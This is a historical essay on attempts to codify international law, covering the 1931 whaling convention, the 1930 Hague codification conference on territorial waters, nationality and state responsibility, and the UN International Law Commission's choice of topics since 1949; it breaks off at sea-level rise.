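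Whales were his main example. They were too large to hide and bred too slowly to replace their losses. Hunters had exterminated them in the north, according to Suárez, and ships from all over the world were now pursuing the rest around Antarctica. He put the annual Antarctic kill at 1,500 to 2,000 and the number of whales left at no more than 10,000 or 12,000. On those figures, hunters were killing between an eighth and a fifth of the remaining whales each year.

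Suárez was right to call his total tentative. Worldwide records were so poor that in April 1929, according to *International Whaling Statistics*, a committee of marine scientists and officials asked Norway to set up a central office to collect them. His case for regulation did not depend on the exact number, but setting a safe catch would have required a much better count.

He proposed a conference of all the maritime powers, including marine zoologists and people from the industry as well as jurists. It would consider reserved zones that whalers and fishermen could use in rotation, closed seasons, minimum ages for killing animals, and ways to supervise the rules. He wanted an agreement "on an economic and biological and not on a political or commercial basis". That was perhaps too hopeful, since a closed season costs whaling companies money whatever its purpose.

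Anderson observed that the subject needed new legislation because no generally accepted rules covered it. The subject was urgent, but the law on it was not mature. Interest was also uneven. Suárez's chart of marine wealth marked species that were particularly important to six northern European countries and of some concern to four others.

The Assembly concluded that the subject needed more thorough investigation before a conference could be considered, and gave the work to the League's Economic Committee. The committee consulted experts from countries including Norway, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The wider plan had been to protect life in the sea, but by the 1930 Assembly the committee had produced a draft convention only on whaling.

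### The whaling convention of 1931

Governments concluded the *Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* at Geneva on 24 September 1931 (text reprinted by the US Marine Mammal Commission). It applied in all the world's waters, including the high seas, but only to baleen whales, which filter their food through plates in the mouth. It did not cover sperm whales, which have teeth.

The convention banned killing all right whales. It also protected calves, immature whales and females with calves. Whaling ships had to obtain a licence from their own government, or at least notify it and receive a certificate. Factories had to extract oil from specified parts of the carcass, and governments had to send catch statistics to a bureau in Oslo. Crews' pay had to depend to a considerable extent on the size, species, value and oil yield of the whales, not just their number, which gave gunners less reason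 to shoot small ones.

But the parties set no limit on the total catch. They also left out closed seasons and reserved zones, both of which Suárez had proposed. A ship with the right papers could kill as many adult blue or fin whales as it could find. The ban on killing "immature" whales did not define maturity by length or age. Each government was responsible for punishing offenders within its own jurisdiction, and there was no international inspection.

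Whaling was changing while governments negotiated. Whalers had previously cut up their catch alongside the factory ship, preferably in a sheltered harbour. *The International Whaling Situation* (1938) describes how newer ships hauled whales up a slipway onto the deck and processed them in almost any weather. In October 1926, nine months after the experts sent out Suárez's report, three expeditions began hunting along the edge of the Antarctic ice. Ships that could work at sea needed harbours less, so coastal governments had less control over them. This made international rules more necessary, but also meant that a treaty without a catch limit would do little to slow the industry.

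The convention needed eight ratifications, including those of Norway and Britain, which together did most of the world's whaling. Requiring both made sense, because rules that left out either would have missed much of the catch, but it also made delay possible. British ratification brought the convention into force on 16 January 1935, more than three years after its conclusion. According to *Leviathan and League*, a newspaper article from 1937, Britain's ratification did not at first cover its overseas territories. Under the convention, ships registered in excluded territories were also exempt.

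The convention gave right whales and calves their first worldwide legal protection, though only from the ships it covered. It did not protect the main species from overhunting, and governments soon had to fill some of the gaps. A 1937 agreement, which the Marine Mammal Commission also reprints, set minimum lengths of 70 feet for blue whales and 55 feet for fin whales, and extended protection to small sperm whales. In 1946 governments negotiated another whaling convention. Its preamble, in the International Whaling Commission's *The Convention*, refers to certain species as "now depleted in numbers".

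## Why one subject out of three produced a convention in 1930

In 1927 the League's Assembly chose nationality, territorial waters and the responsibility of states as the three subjects. The League then appointed a Preparatory Committee of five lawyers, from Britain, Chile, France, Italy and the Netherlands. In 1928 the committee sent governments a list of points on each subject. It used the answers to write "bases of discussion", numbered propositions from which delegates could start negotiating. There were 28 on territorial waters and about 30 on responsibility.

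The experts of 1927 had wanted draft conventions instead of bases of discussion. A draft convention lets a government see what it would gain in one article in return for what it gives up in another. With only the bases, delegates had to work out these trade-offs at the conference, where they had a month for three subjects.

The conference met at The Hague from 13 March to 12 April 1930. According to the League of Nations' *Final Act* (1930), 47 governments took part and the Soviet Union sent observers. Each subject had its own committee, which was difficult for Brazil, Bulgaria, Iceland and Uruguay because they had sent only one delegate each.

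Delegates adopted a convention on nationality and three protocols, which were short separate treaties on the same subject that a state could join without joining the convention. They provisionally approved thirteen articles on territorial waters but concluded no convention, and the committee on responsibility could not submit a report. Few lawyers would have predicted this. Britain had considered the law on responsibility especially ready to write down. But J. Gustavo Guerrero of El Salvador, presenting the nationality convention, told delegates that nationality was the clearest example of a question for each state alone to decide (League of Nations, *Acts of the Conference for the Codification of International Law*, 1930).

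### Territorial waters

Delegates agreed on much of the law, including that a coastal state has sovereignty over a belt of sea along its shore and that foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through it, meaning they may pass if they do nothing against the state's security, public policy or fiscal interests. But they could not agree on how wide the belt should be. The League of Nations' *Report of the Second Commission* (1930) attributes the disagreement largely to differences in geography and economic conditions. Some delegations also worried about how a peacetime rule would affect neutrality in war, although in 1925 the experts had postponed all questions of war.

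The Preparatory Committee had suggested a three-part package. The territorial sea would be three miles wide, but certain named states could have a wider one. There would also be a "contiguous zone" beyond the territorial sea, reaching no more than twelve miles from the coast, where a state could act against foreign ships to protect its security and enforce its customs and health rules.

Suppose a smuggler anchors five miles out and waits for small boats to collect his cargo. If the territorial sea is three miles wide and there is no contiguous zone, the coastal state generally cannot act against him. If the territorial sea is six miles wide, he is in the state's territory. With a three-mile sea and a contiguous zone, customs officers can search his ship, but it is still on the high seas for other purposes. The zone was therefore meant to give coastal states the control they wanted most, in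 return for accepting a narrow territorial sea.

On 3 April, at the suggestion of Japan's delegate, each delegation briefly stated its position. This was not a vote, and France's delegate stressed that the statements were provisional. Counting them gives 18 delegations for three miles, 4 for four miles and 12 for six. Chile would accept either six miles without a zone or three with one. Czechoslovakia, which had no coast, and the Soviet Union named no figure.

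| Preferred breadth | Wanted or accepted a contiguous zone as part of their position | Opposed a zone, reserved their view or did not ask for one |
|---|---|---|
| Three miles (18) | Belgium, Egypt, Estonia, France, Germany, Poland | Australia, Britain, Canada, China, Denmark, Greece, India, Irish Free State, Japan, Netherlands, South Africa, United States |
| Four miles (4) | Finland, Norway | Iceland, Sweden |
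| Six miles (12) | Cuba, Latvia, Persia, Portugal, Spain, Turkey | Brazil, Colombia, Italy, Romania, Uruguay, Yugoslavia |
| Six miles, or three with a zone (1) | Chile | |

Some of these positions were more flexible than the table suggests. Greece saw no need for a zone but could accept one. Portugal wanted twelve miles but would settle for six if it also got a six-mile zone in which it could police fishing. Sweden and Norway claimed four miles for themselves and were willing to recognise wider belts that other countries had long used.

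Britain's delegate gave three reasons for supporting a three-mile belt of territorial waters: it was already the law for maritime countries with almost 80% of the world's shipping tonnage, the conference had accepted that coastal states had full sovereignty over the belt, and a narrow belt was best for freedom of navigation. The tonnage figure helps explain the deadlock, because the three-mile countries owned most of the ships but made up only about half of the delegations that named a breadth. Many of the other delegations cared more about what foreign ships did near their coasts.

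Governments could not agree on the breadth of the territorial sea or on the zone, because each question depended on the other. Several needed control over customs, security or fishing beyond three miles, and would consider a narrow territorial sea only if a zone gave them that control. But some of the firmest supporters of three miles refused to offer a zone, partly because they feared that it would gradually turn into territorial sea and so end the three-mile limit. Without a zone, they had little to offer the states that wanted more than three miles.

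Governments also disagreed about what the zone was for. Some would accept customs control but not security powers, which they thought were either dangerous to shipping or unnecessary because states already had a right of self-defence. Others considered security powers most important. Several wanted to enforce fishing laws there. Opponents of any general zone preferred customs agreements between neighbours, which could take account of local conditions.

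The package would probably have failed even if Britain and Japan had accepted a zone. Among the delegations that preferred a wider territorial sea, only Chile and Finland said they would accept three miles in exchange for a zone. With them, 20 of the 35 delegations that named a breadth would have accepted three miles. Half of the countries that favored six miles wanted a zone as well, so they did not see it as a substitute.

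The proposal to name exceptions failed too. Some three-mile countries would accept no exceptions. The countries that might have benefited thought a special list was arbitrary and did not want a treaty to grant them as a favour what they already claimed as a right.

This disagreement also kept the articles that were ready from becoming a convention. One sub-committee had agreed on thirteen, on matters such as innocent passage, arrests on foreign ships, and the pursuit of offenders out to sea. A few delegations wanted to put these into a convention and leave the breadth for later. Most refused, because governments had accepted many of the articles as compromises, on the understanding that breadth would be agreed too. Someone suggested a convention that states could ratify at once but that would enter into force only after a later agreement on breadth. Delegates instead attached the articles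 to the committee's report and asked the League to send them to governments.

A second sub-committee worked on where to measure the belt from. Three miles from a line across the mouth of a bay can take in far more water than three miles from the beach. Most of its members would accept a line of up to ten miles across a bay if a test excluded slight curves in the coast, and the United States and France each proposed a geometrical one. France accepted a breadth of three miles only if it was satisfied with the starting line, and Denmark would not make a final decision until it knew the rules on bays. But the full committee would not approve the sub-committee's articles, even provisionally, without an agreed breadth.

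The conference's committee observed that a general agreement on fisheries would reduce some states' need for a contiguous zone. But the conference had no power to deal with fisheries, because the Assembly had sent that subject to the Economic Committee in 1927. Delegates at The Hague therefore could not offer Portugal a fisheries agreement in return for accepting a narrower territorial sea.

### The responsibility of states

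The third subject was when a state is responsible for harm to foreigners on its territory. The bases of discussion covered broken contracts, unpaid public debts, wrongful imprisonment, riots, failures by courts and police, and how much compensation was due. Britain expected agreement because arbitrators had decided many such cases. But most of the answers depended on one principle that governments disputed.

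If police stand by while a mob loots a foreign merchant's shop, and they did nothing for local shopkeepers either, the merchant probably has no international claim under the principle of equal treatment, because the state owes him no more than it owes its own nationals. An international minimum standard would require the state to provide a basic level of protection, and treating everyone equally badly would be no defence.

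Supporters of equal treatment argued that people who live or trade abroad accept local conditions, and that a higher standard would make foreigners a privileged class. They also had reason to worry that strong countries could use their citizens' claims to interfere in weak ones, since the reverse rarely happened. Guerrero had taken this side in his 1926 report for the League's experts. Supporters of a minimum standard replied that, without one, a government could escape all responsibility by mistreating its own people too. This is a good objection, but it does not settle who decides the minimum. If the minimum was to come from past arbitrations, weaker states could reasonably complain that they had had little influence over the rules.

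The dispute reached a crisis over the bases on insufficient protection of foreigners. China proposed that a state should be liable for harm to foreigners by private persons only if it had plainly failed to take the measures that could be expected for its own nationals. Textbooks usually give the division as 21 states in favour of the minimum standard and 17 against.

A majority of 21 to 17 was of little use because it was well short of two-thirds and the 17 could refuse to ratify whatever the others adopted. The minority probably included many of the states against which foreigners most often brought claims. A convention among the 21 would mostly have bound governments that already accepted its main principle.

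Lack of time seems to be only part of the reason for the failure, though the Final Act gives no other, stating only that the committee was "unable to complete its study". The committee last considered the bases on 4 April, according to its minutes in the fourth volume of the League of Nations' *Acts of the Conference for the Codification of International Law* (1930). It met again only on 11 April, to discuss procedure and the publication of its minutes and to close. The conference lasted a month, and a committee that was merely slow would have used that week, though members may have gone on negotiating in private. The committee had approved some texts at first reading, and its rapporteur, Charles de Visscher of Belgium, had drafted a report, but it did not discuss the report or the final wording of the texts.

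In 1931 the British government said more bluntly that much of the committee's work had been diplomatic bargaining over possible concessions, and that delegates had failed to agree "even on the most fundamental points".

### Nationality

Governments were just as divided on nationality. Some countries gave their nationality to anyone born on their soil (*jus soli*), and others to the children of their nationals wherever they were born (*jus sanguinis*). A child born in Argentina to Italian parents therefore had two nationalities, and both countries could call him up for military service. A child born in a *jus sanguinis* country to parents with no nationality might have none.

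Countries had chosen these rules for political reasons. Immigration countries wanted to absorb newcomers, while emigration countries wanted emigrants to remain their nationals. Italy's delegate, Amedeo Giannini, said that his country had nearly ten million people abroad and that the problem concerned population, not law. Romania's delegate considered the difference between the two systems insurmountable.

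The nationality committee did not try to overcome it. In 22 meetings it looked for particular cases that states could settle without giving up their system, and wrote a *Convention on Certain Questions Relating to the Conflict of Nationality Laws*. The title is accurate. The convention confirms that each state decides under its own law who its nationals are. It then deals with some of the consequences:

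- A state may not give diplomatic protection to one of its nationals against another state of which he is also a national.
- Any third state must treat a person with several nationalities as if he had only one.
- A woman who marries a foreigner loses her nationality under her own country's law only if she acquires her husband's.
- If a husband takes a new nationality during the marriage, his wife's nationality changes only with her consent.
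- A child whose parents are unknown has the nationality of the country of birth.

The protocols covered matters on which fewer governments agreed. One exempts people with more than one nationality who usually live in one of their countries, and have their closest ties there, from military service in the others. Another applies to countries that do not grant nationality solely because a person was born there (*jus soli*). It gives a child born in such a country its nationality if the mother is a national and the father is stateless or of unknown nationality. Both protocols won the votes of more than two-thirds of the delegations present in committee. The third, which the conference called a special protocol, won only a simple majority. It covers when a country may return a stateless person who is destitute or otherwise unwanted to the country of his last nationality.

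The convention left out the most important questions. It did not choose between the two systems, abolish dual nationality or guarantee everyone a nationality. It still let a country take away a woman's nationality for marrying a foreigner, as long as she did not become stateless. The conference only recommended that states study equality of the sexes in nationality law. Britain's delegate said his government strongly favoured such equality, but he had proposed no amendment because the committee was too divided. Delegates left the proof of nationality, such as the legal value of certificates, to a later conference.

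All 35 delegations that voted in the committee supported the convention, but the United States announced on 10 April that its delegation would not sign. It could not accept some of the provisions, and it preferred to wait because signing would have required too many reservations (statements by which a state excludes parts of a treaty for itself). In 1931 the American government named its two objections, which concerned expatriation and the nationality of married women. American law had treated giving up one's nationality as a right since 1868, whereas the convention generally required a person born with two nationalities to get permission before giving one up. The United States did sign the protocol on military obligations.

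Giannini was annoyed that some states had asked Italy for concessions and then refused to sign. "I made concessions, and I shall leave with empty hands," he said. He said he would sign the convention with reservations but would not sign the protocols, and that his government would wait to see what others did before ratifying. Other governments may have reasoned similarly. In autumn 1930 Cuba's delegate to the Assembly pointed out that no state had yet ratified the convention. The protocol on military obligations entered into force on 25 May 1937. The convention and the protocol on children of stateless fathers followed on 1 July 1937, more than seven years after the conference. The special protocol did not enter into force during the League's lifetime.

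Nationality produced a convention mainly because delegates could divide it up. A rule about foundlings works whether or not states agree about married women. So the committee could keep the rules that everyone would vote for, move the more contested ones into protocols, turn the rest into recommendations, and let each state make reservations. By contrast, most other concessions on territorial waters depended on agreeing how wide those waters should be, and one principle affected most of the rules on responsibility. Before the conference, the experts and the Assembly had asked whether subjects were desirable, realizable, important and urgent, but not whether delegates could still agree on part of a subject if they failed on the main point.

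The convention was easier to adopt because it omitted whatever governments disputed and let them opt out of much of the rest, but for the same reasons it changed less. In 1931 Sweden, which had proposed the undertaking in 1924, wrote that the conference's results had been "of little practical value".

### The conference's advice on preparation

Delegates blamed some of their difficulties on poor preparation. In the last of its general recommendations, Recommendation IV, the conference proposed five steps for next time:

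1. A committee selects subjects and explains briefly why agreement on each looks possible and desirable. Governments give their opinions, and the League's Council then draws up a list for study.
2. A suitable body writes a draft convention on each subject, drawing on legal scholarship and actual practice.
3. Governments comment on the essential points of the drafts, and the Council tries to get as many replies as possible.
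4. Every government receives the others' replies. It can then comment again, and must say whether the draft should go before a conference.
5. The Council may put on the conference's agenda the subjects that a very large majority of the participating powers have formally approved.

The main change from 1927 was that governments would decide on a subject after seeing a draft and one another's objections. A government can easily favour a conference on territorial waters while it imagines that the others will accept its own limit, but this is harder once it has read their replies.

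The process had lacked more than information. The League had published governments' replies with the bases of discussion in 1929, so anyone could have seen how far apart the governments were. But as the Netherlands pointed out in 1931, the Preparatory Committee had no authority to advise against a conference after reading the replies, and no other League body seriously considered whether to hold one. The fourth and fifth steps would have filled this gap.

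The Assembly discussed the results in October 1930, praised the recommendations, postponed any decision for a year and asked governments for their views. Seventeen had replied by late July 1931. The League of Nations published the replies as *Progressive Codification of International Law* (1931), with five issued in May and the other twelve in a second series in July. Several governments offered little more than good wishes. India doubted that further attempts in the near future would achieve anything practical, and Italy thought the League had more urgent work. Most of the others wanted to continue but disagreed about what had gone wrong.

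### Making rules and stating them

Britain's explanation was that the conference had confused stating existing law with making new rules. It called stating existing law "consolidation" and making rules by treaty "codification", a word that has a different meaning in the later Statute of the International Law Commission.

According to Britain, the League had prepared to consolidate existing law and had chosen the three subjects because people thought them the most ready for it. But many delegates had come to defend rules that suited their own countries. Most of the nationality convention was new law. The articles on the territorial sea were largely existing law but covered only part of the subject. Britain concluded that the delegates might have done more useful work if everyone had recognised from the start that all three subjects required new rules. It doubted that any important subjects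 were suitable for consolidation, and wanted the League to concentrate on law-making treaties.

The report on territorial waters contains evidence for this account. The conference had told its committees not to state the existing law, so the territorial waters committee tried to agree on a breadth for the future. But recognising this earlier would not have brought the countries that favoured three miles any closer to those that favoured six. Britain had also added to the confusion, because its delegate defended three miles partly by arguing that it was already law.

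France was more concerned about the harm that a failed attempt could do. An international court might be willing to treat a rule as custom, but if governments then try to write the rule down and fail, a state facing a claim under it can cite their disagreement. France therefore thought that treaties should set rules for the future rather than declare what custom is, and should leave scholars and judges to decide whether customary law had changed. Britain made the same argument about responsibility, and Belgium's delegate had warned the Assembly in 1930 that careless attempts could weaken law that was still forming.

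The danger is real, though it is hard to tell how large it was. The 17 states that opposed a minimum standard at The Hague had presumably opposed it before, and the conference made their view public. A court that had treated the standard as generally accepted might have been mistaken. France's method would not remove the risk entirely, because a lawyer can cite a failed negotiation whatever its organisers intended.

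Other governments disliked the distinction or thought it mattered less. The United States wanted conventions to declare existing custom, with whatever additions modern conditions required. Sweden argued that a subject should not be excluded just because custom already covered it, since many customary rules were out of date or too vague for courts to use. It agreed that a conference should adopt useful rules without deciding whether they were old or new. The Netherlands observed that one government may regard a rule as new law while another has followed it for years. The Irish Free State thought the distinction might matter less in practice than some supposed, as long as the result was a clear text that states expressly accepted.

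The Dutch and Irish view is more useful for choosing subjects. A selection committee that had to sort subjects into old and new law could not have classified the breadth of the territorial sea, because governments disagreed about whether a rule existed.

### Fewer and easier subjects

Governments agreed more widely that the conference had taken on too much. The United States suggested that future conferences deal with one subject, or at most two, and that the first few subjects be less controversial. France warned against giving one conference too many unrelated questions. Italy said that different questions require different delegates, and that the difficulty of organising this outweighed the time saved by holding one meeting.

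These precautions are sensible, but a shorter agenda would have helped some subjects more than others. With another month, delegates might have finished the rules on bays. Another month is less likely to have persuaded the 17 states to accept a minimum standard, since the responsibility committee left its last week unused.

Cuba went furthest in the direction of easy subjects. It argued that the League had picked topical questions, which were usually the hardest because states disagreed about them. Instead, the League should draw up a table of everything in public international law on which agreement was conceivable, and sort it into three classes:

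- subjects with no substantial difficulty
- subjects made doubtful by differences of practice or standpoint
- subjects on which there was serious disagreement among scholars, in practice and between diplomats

Governments could add to the table and say which subjects they wanted to take first. Work would begin with the easy class, and each success would help prepare the next, until there was a code that most states could accept.

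This reversed the reasoning of 1927, when the Assembly had dropped piracy and diplomatic privileges partly because they were not important enough. Such subjects would have fared better under Cuba's plan, and a few early successes might have given the League some practice and credibility. But the plan relied on someone being able to tell which subjects were easy, and Britain had wrongly expected the law on responsibility to be comparatively easy to write down. The plan also assumed that agreement on easy subjects would make hard ones easier, but a treaty on the ranks of diplomats would not have given Portugal any reason to accept a narrower territorial sea.

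Cuba did not consistently follow its own advice. At the 1930 Assembly, its delegate had asked the Council to consider putting the nationality of women before the next conference, although governments had just failed to agree on this important question.

### Who should choose and draft

The Irish Free State proposed to do without a separate diplomatic conference. A standing committee would propose subjects to the Assembly, giving special weight to their chance of success. Its members would be technically qualified but would represent governments, including important ones outside the League. If the Assembly approved a subject, the committee would draft a convention and send it to governments. The Assembly's legal committee would then examine the text and could return it for more work. Once the Assembly approved the text, states could join the convention immediately.

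A government representative knows better than an independent professor what his ministry will accept. A text that failed one year could also come back the next, whereas at The Hague everything had to be ready by 12 April. But government representatives may exclude any subject their ministers find inconvenient, including ones that other states badly need. Poland supported a committee of legal experts like the one the Irish delegation had suggested in 1930.

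Japan wanted to keep conferences but prepare them differently. It supported having a preliminary draft convention written by a body that represented the world's principal legal systems, as the judges of the Permanent Court of International Justice had to under the court's election rules. Japan also wanted the drafters to consult legal scholars and to be freer to defend their draft at the conference than the drafters at The Hague had been. A drafter who can explain an article's wording may prevent delegates from accidentally undoing a compromise. The proposal would not have helped much where delegates understood the text and opposed it.

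The Netherlands doubted that a special selection committee was wise. It thought that few subjects outside the work of the League's technical bodies were then ripe for a convention, and that a committee set up to find subjects might feel obliged to propose some anyway. The result would be failure, or a convention with so few rules that it was a step backwards. The Dutch government preferred to let the Assembly's legal committee look for subjects each year, with a small temporary committee to draft a convention on each one.

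It also suggested that if only some governments accepted a preliminary draft, the Council could invite those governments to a conference of their own, an approach that had worked for bills of exchange and cheques. This might have saved part of the work on territorial waters, since states that agreed on three miles could have made a treaty among themselves. But that treaty would not have bound the countries whose six-mile claims the three-mile states objected to.

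The Dutch reply ended with a warning that if governments mainly wanted to preserve their own laws, no method would work and better preparation would only make failure more likely. The last point may be right, because careful preparation gives each government more time to find out exactly what it would lose.

### The resolution of 25 September 1931

The Assembly adopted a new procedure on 25 September 1931. Any state or group of states, inside or outside the League, could propose a subject, with an explanatory memorandum. The Assembly would decide whether the subject looked suitable. If no existing League body could deal with it, the Council would appoint a committee of experts to write a draft convention. The Assembly would then decide whether to keep the subject and send the draft to governments. The experts could revise the draft after reading the governments' comments, and governments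 could comment on the revision. Finally, the Assembly would decide whether to submit the draft to a conference.

This was close to the Dutch proposal and included the drafts and repeated consultations that Recommendation IV had called for. The resolution also stated that the new conventions should not endanger customary law, which had been a French and British concern. The International Law Commission's history of the period describes the resolution's main theme as stronger government influence at every stage, a theme that the Commission's Statute later took up.

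The Assembly could now stop a subject at three points before a conference met, two of them after experts had written a draft. In 1924 it had left the choice of subjects to jurists, because it thought that asking governments to name subjects might embarrass them. Under the new procedure, a government had to propose a subject and the Assembly had to agree before it could reach the jurists.

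## How the UN's International Law Commission has chosen its topics since 1949

The League never held another codification conference, but when the UN General Assembly created the International Law Commission (ILC) in 1947, it put many ideas from the League's 1931 resolution on procedure into the ILC's Statute, as Wood notes. It also gave experts back part of the choice of topics. States nominate the ILC's members and the Assembly elects them, but they serve as individuals, not as representatives of governments. The ILC had 15 members at first and has had 34 since 1981. They work part-time. In 1951 the ILC asked to become a full-time body, but the Assembly did not agree.

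### Two routes to a topic

Under the Statute, a topic that requires new law comes from outside the ILC. Article 16 covers proposals that the General Assembly refers to the ILC. Article 17 covers proposals and draft conventions from member states, other principal UN organs such as the Economic and Social Council, specialised agencies, and official bodies that governments have set up to develop international law.

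The ILC itself looks for topics to codify. Article 18 requires it to survey "the whole field of international law" and to make recommendations to the Assembly when it considers the codification of a topic "necessary or desirable". It must give priority to any question the Assembly asks it to deal with.

The League's experts also had to consider whether a subject was "realizable", a test that Article 18 does not include. Liang explained that the League's committee was preparing for a conference, so it needed subjects that governments could turn into a treaty. The ILC could instead end its work with a published report or an Assembly resolution, so a topic with no prospect of a treaty might still be worth codifying. He thought the difficulties of 1930 had partly inspired this change. It freed the ILC from the test that had led the League to drop extradition, but it also meant that the ILC could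 choose topics without considering whether governments would sign anything.

Article 18 requires the ILC to submit recommendations to the Assembly, but leaves open whether it must wait for an answer before it starts codifying a topic. At the ILC's first session, from April to June 1949, members decided by ten votes to three that it did not have to wait. The minority had a reasonable case, since a duty to recommend topics seems odd if the recommendation decides nothing. But on 6 December 1949 the Assembly approved that part of the ILC's report, and Liang took this as acceptance of the majority's view.

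The ILC has made little use of this freedom. According to the United Nations' *The Work of the International Law Commission* (2012), it has generally sought the Assembly's endorsement before studying a topic in substance. This is prudent because the Assembly later decides what to do with the draft.

Fewer proposals for topics now come from outside the ILC. In the early years the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council sent it a number of proposals. By 1996 the ILC was concerned that others rarely used the provisions that let them propose topics, and it recommended that the Assembly encourage UN bodies to do so.

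### Lauterpacht's survey and the fourteen topics

The ILC started its first survey from a memorandum by the UN Secretariat, the *Survey of International Law*, which Wood attributes to Hersch Lauterpacht, a professor of international law at Cambridge. Wood credits this memorandum and a second survey in 1971 as the main inspiration for the ILC's work for almost fifty years.

Liang, whose division issued the memorandum, wanted the ILC to plan for the whole of international law before it took up any part. The League had picked isolated subjects without such a plan. Since the ILC could not codify everything at once, he suggested choosing the order on practical grounds, such as how much material was available, whether suitable experts could be found, and whether the League or the Harvard researchers had already worked on the subject. These criteria save work but favour old subjects over new ones.

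The ILC reviewed 25 topics in six meetings between 13 and 21 April 1949, and provisionally chose 14 of them. The table gives the main result of each.

| Topic chosen in 1949 | Main result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of states and governments | The ILC never studied it in substance | Never completed |
| Succession of states and governments | Conventions on treaties (1978) and on state property, archives and debts (1983) | First in force, second not in force |
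| Immunity of states and their property from foreign courts | Convention (2004) | Not in force |
| Jurisdiction over crimes committed abroad | The ILC never studied it in substance as a separate topic | Never completed |
| High seas | Convention (1958) | In force |
| Territorial waters | Convention (1958) | In force |
| Nationality, including statelessness | Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness (1961) | In force |
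| Treatment of aliens | Partial work under other topics | Never completed |
| Right of asylum | Repeated postponement | Never completed |
| Law of treaties | Vienna Convention (1969) | In force |
| Diplomatic relations and immunities | Vienna Convention (1961) | In force |
| Consular relations and immunities | Vienna Convention (1963) | In force |
| State responsibility | Articles (2001) | Non-binding text |
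| Arbitral procedure | Model rules (1958) | Non-binding text |

Seven of the fourteen topics, counting succession, led to at least one convention that is now in force. This is a much better record than the League's, although the ILC has had far more time. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties came 20 years after the list, the articles on state responsibility came 52 years after it, and the convention on state immunity came 55 years after it.

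The League's experts had already considered half of the topics: nationality, territorial waters, state responsibility, diplomats, consuls, lawsuits against foreign states, and crimes committed abroad. Work on diplomatic privileges was the most successful. In 1927 Politis thought universal agreement on them would be somewhat difficult, but governments adopted a convention in 1961, and it entered into force three years later.

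Progress on three of the League's other subjects depended on leaving out the part that had caused trouble. In 1958 governments agreed to a convention on the territorial sea without fixing the sea's breadth, a step most delegations had refused to take in 1930. The work on nationality led to a convention on statelessness, which again left each state free to choose its general rules on who its nationals are. On state responsibility, the ILC began with the treatment of foreigners, the subject of the dispute at The Hague, but later dropped it. The text it finished in 2001 covers general matters, such as when an act counts as the act of a state and what the state must do to make amends, but does not settle how well a state must treat foreigners.

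Other UN bodies influenced the ILC's order of work almost from the start. The ILC first gave priority to the law of treaties, arbitral procedure and the high seas. The Assembly then asked it to add territorial waters, and the Economic and Social Council proposed nationality. In 1952 the Assembly also asked for work on diplomatic relations. The ILC put off a decision on that request for a year and began the work in 1954.

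According to the International Law Commission's guide to its own programme, the Commission had completed nine pieces of work by 1958, eight of them from its original list. Its members thought they could finish only about one a year without lowering their standards. This limited how many topics the Commission could take on, though it could return later to those it had passed over.

### Asylum, and topics that grew out of other topics

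The ILC repeatedly postponed work on the right of asylum, and no treaty had resulted by the end of 1977. In 1959 the Assembly asked the ILC to codify the subject as soon as it considered this advisable. The ILC deferred it in 1960, put it on its future programme in 1962, and decided in 1967 not to take it up for the time being. That December the Assembly adopted its own declaration on territorial asylum. A UN conference met in Geneva in January and February 1977 to discuss a treaty but ended inconclusively. It recommended that the Assembly consider a further session, but the Assembly did not act on this. Later that year the ILC concluded that asylum did not appear to need its active attention in the near future.

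The ILC's reluctance looks sensible in light of the conference, though a draft that experts had prepared over several years might have given delegates a better start. The Assembly's request was also weak. It asked for work only when the ILC thought it "advisable", so members could postpone the topic without rejecting it.

By the end of 2011 the ILC had added 31 more topics to its programme, and the United Nations volume sorts 30 of them by origin. Nine were special assignments from the Assembly, such as drawing up the principles of the Nuremberg judgment. Six were follow-ups to topics on the 1949 list that the Assembly had referred to the ILC, and nine more had some connection with that list. Only six were new topics unconnected to it, including the use of international rivers and the protection of people in disasters. The 31st topic, on making evidence of customary law easier to find, came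 from the Statute.

The ILC often found new topics in questions that a finished convention had left unresolved. Its draft articles on the law of treaties did not cover what happens to a treaty when war breaks out between the parties. The Vienna Convention also left that question open, and the ILC took it up as a separate topic decades later. The ILC also spent years on gaps and ambiguities in the convention's rules on reservations. Choosing topics this way is reasonable for maintaining a body of law, but less reliable for noticing problems that no existing convention addresses.

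### The criteria and the long-term programme

Since 1992 the ILC has chosen its future work by a more regular procedure. A topic normally goes through these steps:

1. A member of the ILC, or sometimes the Secretariat, writes a short outline of the topic. It sets out the main issues, the existing treaties, laws and court decisions, what scholars have written, and the advantages and disadvantages of preparing a report, a study or a draft convention.
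2. A working group examines the outline and decides whether to recommend the topic.
3. The ILC's Planning Group and then the full ILC consider the recommendation. If they agree, the topic joins the long-term programme of work, a list of topics judged suitable for future study, and the ILC attaches a syllabus to its annual report.
4. Governments comment in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee.
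5. The ILC decides whether to move the topic to its active programme. It usually appoints a special rapporteur, the member who researches the topic and proposes a text.
6. Members adopt a draft at a first reading. Governments normally have a year or more to comment before the second reading, after which the ILC sends the final text to the Assembly with a recommendation.

In 1997 and 1998 the ILC settled the criteria for the third step. A topic should be concrete and feasible, and it should reflect the needs of states for the codification and development of international law. State practice on it should be at a "sufficiently advanced stage". The ILC agreed that it could also look beyond its traditional subjects, to areas where the law was changing and to "pressing concerns of the international community as a whole".

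The ILC uses state practice to judge whether the law on a topic is mature, and the allowance for pressing concerns lets it consider urgency as well. These criteria can conflict, because governments have usually had little time to build up practice on a new problem. The ILC has no formula for weighing them, so members can use the allowance to admit a topic with little state practice, or cite the lack of practice to keep it out.

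None of the criteria clearly requires governments to be willing to be bound. "Feasible" comes closest, but the full phrase is feasible "for progressive development and codification", which suggests that the ILC can produce a useful text, not that parliaments will ratify it. Governments can object in the Sixth Committee, and their comments influence the ILC, but a topic can meet every criterion without any state having promised to join a convention. Selection by the ILC is therefore a poor predictor of a treaty, though choosing topics without such promises isn't a mistake for a body that can produce other kinds of text.

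The Assembly has also expressed different degrees of support for the ILC's choices. It endorsed the decisions to study reservations, diplomatic protection and the expulsion of foreigners, but only took note of the decisions to study shared natural resources and disasters. It went further on the responsibility of international organisations, asking the ILC to begin work on the topic.

### Sea-level rise and the topics that wait

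Sea-level rise is one topic that moved quickly. States measure their territorial waters from the coast, so it is unclear whether a state loses waters when a rising sea pushes its coast back. It is also unclear whether an island state would still exist if the sea covered all its land, and what other countries would owe to its people.

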